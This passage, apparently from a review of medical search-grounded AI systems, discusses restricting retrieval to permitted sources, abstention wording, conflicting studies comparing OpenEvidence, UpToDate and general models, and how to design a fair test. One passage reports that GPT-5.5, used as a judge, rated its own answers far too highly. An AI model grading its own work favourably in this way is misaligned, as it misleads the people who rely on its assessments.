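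The new query should target what is missing. *KnowGuard* (2025), a system for diagnostic conversations, searches for the specific evidence it lacks before it abstains, instead of relying on the model's confidence. *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026) has a model draft several answers and turns the disagreements between them into queries. For the boy with scoliosis, drafts naming HHT and neurofibromatosis would have led to a search for each. This method fails when every draft makes the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to turn into a query.

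#### Widen to a second permitted list

When the first permitted source doesn't answer a question, a system can search a second list of permitted sources instead of the whole web. Healink, which Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built and describe in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, does this for questions from patients who have left a clinic. It searches the institution's own documents first, then a list of authoritative websites and PubMed if those documents don't cover the question. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes a system that instead combines open-web search with PubMed, textbooks and Wikipedia.

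Searching in stages keeps the most trusted source in first place, and the system can mark answers that use other sources. But Healink's results don't show how much this helps, because an automatic judge compared the whole system with the same language model working alone, on 400 real questions. With DeepSeek's model, Healink's score for agreement with the doctors' replies rose from 5.87 to 7.33 out of 10, while the score for medical authority rose only from 8.30 to 8.41. Guan and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the patient's own records and prescriptions, so it would be a mistake to credit the second list with the improvement.

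More sources can also add noise. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which adding Wikipedia to PubMed abstracts and textbooks brought in irrelevant material without improving accuracy. A second list works best if it covers what the first one misses, such as drug doses when the first list contains only a radiology site. Chen and colleagues group their ten sites by purpose, which would let a system add only the group it needs.

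#### Search the open web, with a warning

The open web may be the only place to find a drug recall from this morning or a report on a very rare disease. But searching it also brings back the unreliable pages that the restriction was meant to exclude, and adding a warning to the answer does not correct any false claims in it.

Exceptions to the restriction can also become routine. *Beyond Component Strength* (2025) describes a system with 57 documents on general subjects that searches the web whenever its best local relevance score is below 0.6 out of 1. It searched the web for 40% to 42% of queries. A larger collection would probably lower that share, but a clinical system that went outside its permitted source for two in five questions would be barely restricted.

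A relevance score is also a poor trigger, because it measures how similar a text is to the question, not whether the text answers it. The text on scoliosis could easily have scored well for the boy's question. A safer version shows the clinician links from the open web without generating an answer from them.

#### Refer to a clinician

A pharmacist or specialist can ask about the patient, which a search can't. If a patient using the system asks about anything urgent, the system should refer them. Healink checks for questions about life-threatening problems before it does anything else. Clinicians need a more specific referral than "see a doctor", such as to the hospital's poisons service or the radiologist on call.

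There is little evidence on how often people follow advice to see a healthcare professional, and adding that advice doesn't make a wrong answer safe. Mixtral's wrong answer about the boy ended by recommending further investigation by a healthcare professional. The answer also included the suggestion that the nosebleeds might be a clue to the cause of the nodule, but it didn't name that cause, and the main diagnosis was still scoliosis of unknown cause.

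### From the first query to the final message

Suppose a hospital's assistant searches one radiology reference. Its second list has a drug reference and two specialist societies. A doctor asks what a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung arteries) looks like on CT, and what dose of a certain anticoagulant to give a patient on dialysis. The system could work like this:

1. It checks whether the question describes an emergency. If it does, the system shows the right contact immediately. Here the doctor is asking for reference information, so it continues.
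2. It splits the question into two parts, the appearance on CT and the dose.
3. It searches the radiology reference for each part and checks the passages. The first query finds a good description of the clot, but nothing on the dose.
4. It writes down what is missing, "dose for patients on dialysis", and searches the same site again for that. If several pages each held part of the answer, it would give them all to the model and require a citation for each part.
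5. After two queries with no useful result, it moves to the second list, for the dose only. The domain check now uses the second list.
6. The drug reference has a page on the drug with a standard dose, but nothing about dialysis. Two more queries find no other relevant page, so the system stops.
7. The model writes the answer to the first part. Code checks its citations and adds the reason that the second part has no answer, using the record of searches.

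The system runs up to three queries for each part of the question on each list, and stops sooner if two in a row find nothing new and relevant. It widens its search only once. Failed searches don't count as queries, but the system retries each only once, so a broken search engine can't keep it running. In this example it makes six searches: one for the appearance, two for the dose on the first site and three on the second list.

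These limits are a matter of judgement; RaR allows four attempts. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule outside medicine. Its system abstains when it has reached the maximum number of rounds, important parts of the question still lack support, and new searches return mostly unhelpful text and repeatedly leave the same gaps unfilled.

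The doctor would see something like this, with links to both references:

> On CT with contrast, a pulmonary embolism usually appears as a dark gap in the bright contrast inside a lung artery (radiology reference, "Pulmonary embolism"). A search of the radiology reference, the drug reference and two specialist societies found no dose of this anticoagulant for patients on dialysis. The drug reference gives a standard dose but does not mention dialysis, so this answer does not include a dose. I suggest checking with the renal pharmacist before prescribing.

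The message explains in plain language why the system is abstaining and why the evidence it found is not enough, following the advice in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), a paper on tax questions. The message leaves out the standard dose because a hurried doctor could mistake it for the answer.

The wording of the reason for a refusal also matters. In *PassiveQA* (2026), code chooses the reason before a model writes the refusal, and users learn whether the source lacks the topic or only the required detail. A model that chose its own reason could invent one. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), models without retrieval were prompted to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" if they had no relevant information. A user would naturally assume that a search had taken place. Even after a real search, "the search found no dose"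 is more accurate than "there is no recommended dose", because the search may have missed the page.

When the model can answer only part of a question, it also needs to word that part accurately. In Mohammadi's test, most of the remaining errors made the material sound more certain than it was. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" for an English test became "the score needed is 6.5". A stricter judge found such additions in 17% of the covered parts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19% for Llama, even though the models were told to stay within the material. In the doctor's message, the model would be most likely to drop the word "usually".

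## Comparing restricted systems with open-web search and general models

Two studies from 2026 compared general models that could search the whole web with clinical tools that answer from medical sources, and reached opposite conclusions. In one, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant built on the medical reference UpToDate. In the other, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to recent models from the same three companies.

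### The study that general models won

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two clinical tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with a scoring checklist for each. The general models did better. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that OpenAI had made GPT-5, HealthBench and the model that graded the answers, and that no physician had rated any answers.

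For the version Nature Medicine published in June 2026, the researchers switched to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and added ratings by clinicians. On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On 500 HealthBench items, GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

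The benchmark scores are the weaker part of the study. MedQA is public, so the models may have seen its questions in training. The three general models that the study tested also graded the HealthBench answers, by majority vote. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers agree that the clinicians' ratings are the main evidence.

Those ratings cover answers to 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal version of GPT during their work. Three clinicians from a group of twelve scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced it. The comparison also included Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

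| System | Average rating | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1% to 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1% to 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1% to 3% |
| Google AI Overviews | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1% to 3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

Raters often differed by a point on the same answer, but all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall. The systems didn't differ significantly in harmful content or hallucinations, although 100 questions are too few to detect a small difference in rare errors.

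OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84 for clarity. If the overall rating is a simple average of the four dimensions, it averaged 3.37 on the other three, so clarity explains some of its deficit but probably not all. The raters' optional notes on low-scoring answers also suggest that clarity was only part of the problem. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, but it also received 12 about missing safety information, against 4 each for GPT and Claude. Complaints about factual errors were much closer, with 4 for OpenEvidence and 3 each for GPT and Claude.

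UpToDate's rating is hard to interpret because it covers both its answers and its refusals. If raters gave every refusal the lowest score, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. If they gave refusals a 2, the other answers averaged about 3.4, and the general models still scored higher. A hospital would want to know which is true, because refusing one question in five is a different problem from answering badly.

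### The study that OpenEvidence won

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested OpenEvidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Real-POCQi, a set of 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which systems had written them.

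The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. In the main analysis, 100 physicians saw only the text of the answers. The last column shows results from the other 49 physicians, who also saw the citations.

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | OpenEvidence, citations shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
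| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 | +35.7 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 | +46.2 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 | +59.3 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 | +51.6 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 | +59.7 |

In the main analysis, OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, as one would hope from a tool with curated sources, but the physicians couldn't see the sources and presumably judged them from clues such as the name of a guideline in the text. The lead was larger when the citations were visible. However, physicians who use OpenEvidence might recognise its citation style, and about half of the raters had accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred it on accuracy, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders.

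A win difference doesn't measure how many answers were right, because physicians can prefer one answer even when both are correct or both are bad. Physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8's in 38% of comparisons, and in the rest they saw no difference or preferred Claude's. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" ratings as wins, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

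None of the study's authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence. They fixed the analysis plan in advance, and the statistician didn't know which system was which. They have released all the questions, answers and ratings. But the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed (1.2%) completed the evaluation, so the raters may not be typical.

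### Why the two results differ

Web access doesn't explain the conflict. Both teams turned on search for all the general models, although a model with a search tool can still answer without using it.

The questions may explain some of the difference in results. Each study took its questions from people who had chosen one of the competing products or a closely related one. Clinicians probably learn what each tool is good at. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who runs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, says he uses OpenEvidence to look up things like drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If others do the same, the NYU questions would suit general models and the OpenEvidence questions would suit OpenEvidence.

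However, both teams also used HealthBench, and their results still conflict. In the Nature Medicine study, OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT-5.2 on HealthBench items. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first on all five dimensions, with a win difference of 14.1 points on accuracy. The samples and model versions differed, but the scoring probably mattered more. With a checklist, an answer earns points for each listed item it mentions, whereas a physician comparing two answers can judge the one with fewer items to be better advice.

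The checklist is a more likely cause than the models that did the grading, though nobody has tested the two separately. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs as the physicians. The models' rankings generally matched the physicians' on which system was best and differed mainly in the order of the others, although GPT-5.5 rated its own answers far too highly.

How the researchers collected answers could also have affected the ratings. The Nature Medicine team had no access to a programming interface for the clinical tools, so they typed each question into a browser. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's programming interface to avoid the formatting errors and cut-off text that copying from a web page can cause, and they displayed every answer in the same format. Copying may therefore partly explain OpenEvidence's low clarity score in the Nature Medicine study.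 The Nature Medicine team chose not to standardise length or layout because clinicians see these features in practice. This is fair when comparing products, but it makes the ratings a poor way to compare the sources they use.

Answer length had a large effect in the second study. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and finished last on every dimension, while GPT-5.2 was among the leaders in the first study. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points on accuracy when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its win.

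The studies also scored different dimensions, which favoured different systems. Feng and colleagues scored source quality and verifiability, where a tool built around citations should do well. The Nature Medicine study scored clarity, where general models tend to do well. It did not compare citations, an omission that a reviewer criticised. Its 12 raters judged questions from any field, as far as Feng and colleagues could tell, while Feng and colleagues' raters judged only questions in their own specialties.

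Other comparisons fall in between. A reviewer of the Nature Medicine study cited NOHARM, a test of the safety of medical advice, in which a specialised model very narrowly beat the best general model. *Battle of the Bots* compared 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot came top, with ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind.

#### The dispute over the first study

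OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the Nature Medicine study. According to Spichak, the company said that the researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, a senior member of the NYU team, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected that others couldn't reproduce the sample and that the study had no rigorous reference standard. The complaint about the sample is partly justified, because the researchers published their scoring guide and sample questions but not the full set of 100.

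The alleged motive and OpenEvidence's role in the second study are reasons to want a third study by people with no connection to any of the products, but neither shows that a result is wrong.

That study would also need to test current versions. In September 2026, OpenEvidence released three new models and announced that another model, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Newer general models, such as Claude Opus 5, have also appeared.

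### What they show about restricting sources

Neither study isolates the effect of restricting sources. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes OpenEvidence and UpToDate as drawing only from clinical sources, but OpenEvidence also has its own language model, instructions and answer layout, any of which could have produced its win or its loss.

The Nature Medicine ratings suggest that the range of sources did not by itself determine how well a system scored. Google's AI Overviews draw on the open web but scored about the same as the two clinical tools, while the three general models, which could also search the open web, scored much higher.

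Masanneck and colleagues' neurology test is still the best evidence on the effect of restriction itself, because they kept each model the same and changed only the permitted sites. But they used questions that the permitted sites were bound to cover.

### What open-web search adds to the same model

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 282 questions that patients and families had asked a pancreatic cancer helpline. Cancer specialists in training wrote a checklist for each question, and GPT-5 scored the answers against it. GPT-5's scores agreed with those of two of these doctors about as well as the two doctors' scores agreed with each other.

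Zhao and colleagues ran models with and without web search on the 40 questions whose checklists asked for references. Search didn't improve the scores of GPT-5 (73.8 without it, 72.8 with it) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (66.8 and 63.9). Neither drop was statistically significant, and with only 40 questions the study could easily have missed a gain or loss of a few points.

The models sometimes left out correct information when they had search results. When asked about a clinical trial, one model explained the phases of a trial with search off but didn't mention them with search on. Retrieved text can apparently displace information the model would otherwise have included. Restricting search to trusted sites wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since good articles can have the same effect.

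The citations give more support to restriction. These are the shares of criteria asking for references on which each model supplied the right kind of source:

| Model | Right kind of source |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.5% |

Under one criterion, for example, an answer could include information about specific diets only if it linked to studies of diet in pancreatic cancer, so a link to a general health blog would fail. Gemini and Claude often cited general websites where the checklist required peer-reviewed papers.

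Nearly all of Claude's links (95.8%) supported what it had written, the highest share of the three models. So a link can support a claim and still come from a source that a cancer specialist wouldn't accept. A permitted list addresses this problem, which a check on whether pages support the answer would miss. The study had no restricted version, so it is unknown whether such a list would also have raised the models' scores.

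### How the benefit of retrieval varies with model size

In the radiology tests, small models gained most from retrieval and large ones gained little. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a different pattern on multiple-choice medical exams.

| Model | No retrieval | With PubMed abstracts | Average of four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
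| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

On average, retrieval lowered the scores of all five models, by about 3 to 5 points for the small ones and 1 to 2 for the large ones. But Llama 70B fell by 4 points when it searched a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies, and by almost 3 when it searched textbooks. So Nourbakhsh and colleagues aren't quite right that the large models stayed within 1 to 2 points of their scores without retrieval.

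The most likely reason for the difference from radiology is how the evidence was presented to the model. RaR gave small models a report in which GPT-4o-mini had already sorted the evidence for each possible diagnosis. Here, the models received five documents as the search returned them. A small model may benefit from good evidence only if that evidence has already been organised. A hospital that plans to run a small model on its own machines should therefore test the whole system it intends to use, because the radiology gains may not apply.

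Model size alone didn't determine whether search helped. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested models on 100 research questions, chosen because every search method had found enough evidence to answer them. Keyword search raised Llama 70B's accuracy from 41% to 66% and Llama 8B's from 41% to 58%. Qwen 72B, which is about the same size as Llama 70B, fell from 38% to 35%.

They then mixed 20 unrelated documents into the results, and Llama 70B's score dropped from 66% to 26%, well below its score without retrieval. Most systems would pass on fewer irrelevant documents, and the models tested are much weaker than the leading ones. But the test shows how restriction could help or hurt. A narrower search may return less irrelevant text when the permitted site covers the question, but everything it returns will be irrelevant if the site has nothing on the question.

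### How much coverage a restriction needs

A builder can put the benefit on covered questions and the cost on the others into one formula. Let *c* be coverage. Suppose that, compared with open-web search, restriction gains *g* points on the questions the site covers and loses *l* points on the rest. The overall change is then

*cg* − (1 − *c*)*l*

This is positive when *c* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*), which is the break-even coverage.

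In the neurology test, restriction gained about 8 points for the two stronger models and 18 for the weakest. Nobody has measured the loss on uncovered questions, so the table shows several possibilities:

| Loss on uncovered questions | Break-even with a gain of 8 | Break-even with a gain of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 38% | 22% |
| 10 points | 56% | 36% |
| 20 points | 71% | 53% |
| 40 points | 83% | 69% |
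| 60 points | 88% | 77% |

Assuming that restriction loses 20 points on questions the site doesn't cover, it outperforms open-web search only if the site covers more than 71% of users' questions for a strong model, or 53% for a weak one. If open-web search did worse than the restricted system even on uncovered questions, for instance because it mostly found sellers' pages, restriction would be better at any coverage.

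The loss on uncovered questions depends mostly on what the restricted system does when its site has no answer. Suppose it abstains on all of them, while open-web search answers 60% correctly, gets 20% wrong and abstains on the rest. If only correct answers count, restriction loses 60 points on these questions and needs 88% coverage to break even with a strong model. But a wrong answer is usually worse than none. If the builders count one wrong answer as cancelling out one correct answer, the loss falls to 40 points, and if it cancels out two, to 20. The gain of 8 points on covered questions stays about the same under these rules, because restriction barely changed the number of wrong answers from the stronger neurology models.

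Two teams with the same measurements can reasonably make different choices if they disagree about how bad a wrong answer is. Teams should decide that before they see the results.

UpToDate's refusals give a very rough estimate of coverage in practice. If each refusal meant that the reference had no answer, it covered 81 of the 100 NYU questions (95% interval 72% to 87%). That would be just above the break-even point for a strong model and a 20-point loss. But a tool can refuse for other reasons, and it can also answer when its source contains little relevant information.

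#### Restricting only some kinds of question

The formula is more useful when builders apply it to each type of question separately. The made-up radiology site discussed earlier answered 72 of 100 questions. With a gain of 8 points on those questions and a loss of 20 on the rest, restricting every search would raise the overall score by 0.2 points, which isn't worth the trouble.

Only two of its four question types, what a finding looks like (90%) and which scan to do next (75%), were above the break-even point of 71%. If the system restricted search for those two and used wider search for the others, it would gain 2.8 points. This assumes that it always recognises the question type, so the real gain would be somewhat smaller.

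### How to run a fair test

A fair test would compare the same model with and without the restriction, on questions that real users asked. It could work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of questions from the people who will use the system. Use calls to an advice line or requests to a library if possible, since questions typed into one AI product may favour that product.
2. Have two clinicians decide whether the permitted site covers each question, before anyone runs the models. Keep the uncovered questions in the test.
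3. Run each question through a restricted version and an open-web version on the same day. Use the same model, instructions, search engine and number of passages in both, so that the permitted list is the only difference. Add a third version without retrieval, to show whether either search helps at all.
4. Block any page that contains a test question with its answer.
5. Put the answers in one format, remove the citations and give them in random order to two clinicians in the right specialty. Have a third settle disagreements.
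6. Give the citations to different raters, who check them against the answers.

The mix of questions in the first step affects the result. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the French-language site iamedicale.org, summarises a JAMA study of 271 million questions put to the OpenEvidence service. About 33% concerned treatment and only 14% diagnosis, while most published tests concentrate on diagnosis and exam questions. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions were outside the physician's own field. Physicians are least able to notice mistakes on such questions, so a test without these questions would underestimate the harm wrong answers could do. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, but only the company could supply these counts of its users' questions.

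Raters should accept sound advice from any guideline that applies in the users' country, and their answer key shouldn't come only from the permitted site's publisher. Otherwise the restricted version gets credit for agreeing with its source, which may have happened to some extent in the neurology test.

#### Four separate scores

| Score | What the raters record |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the recommendation is right and complete enough to act on |
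| Harmful errors | Whether following the answer could injure a patient, including through a missing warning |
| Abstentions | Whether the system declined to answer, and whether the site had the answer |
| Citation support | Whether each cited page supports the whole claim, and whether it is a source the specialty accepts |

A single average would hide the trade-offs that a restriction is likely to cause. For example, a restricted system might make fewer harmful errors simply because it answers fewer questions. UpToDate's average of 3.17 is hard to break down into its components afterwards. Citation support needs separate scores for whether a link supports the text and whether it leads to the right kind of source. In PanCanBench, nearly all of Claude's links supported the text, but Claude cited the right kind of source for only about half of the criteria for references.

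#### How many questions

Both versions answer the same questions, so only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. Suppose that on covered questions the restricted version alone is right 12% of the time and the open version alone 4% of the time, a gain of 8 points for the restricted version. Detecting this gain with 80% probability would take about 194 covered questions. Detecting a 20-point loss on uncovered questions with the same probability would take about 76, if only one version is right on 40% of them. If the site covers 72% of questions, a random sample of 275 would contain enough of both kinds.

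Having two raters score each answer from the three versions takes 1,650 ratings, fewer than the 1,800 in the Nature Medicine study. A large hospital or a professional society could therefore do this work.

Harmful errors are harder to compare because they are rare. If the restriction prevented a harmful error in 2% of questions and caused one in another 1%, the test would need roughly 2,350 questions to detect the difference. A team with 275 questions should report each harmful error individually, with the pages that led to it, and avoid claiming that the two versions are equally safe. After launch, the team can have clinicians review a sample of answers every month and add the results to its count of harmful errors.
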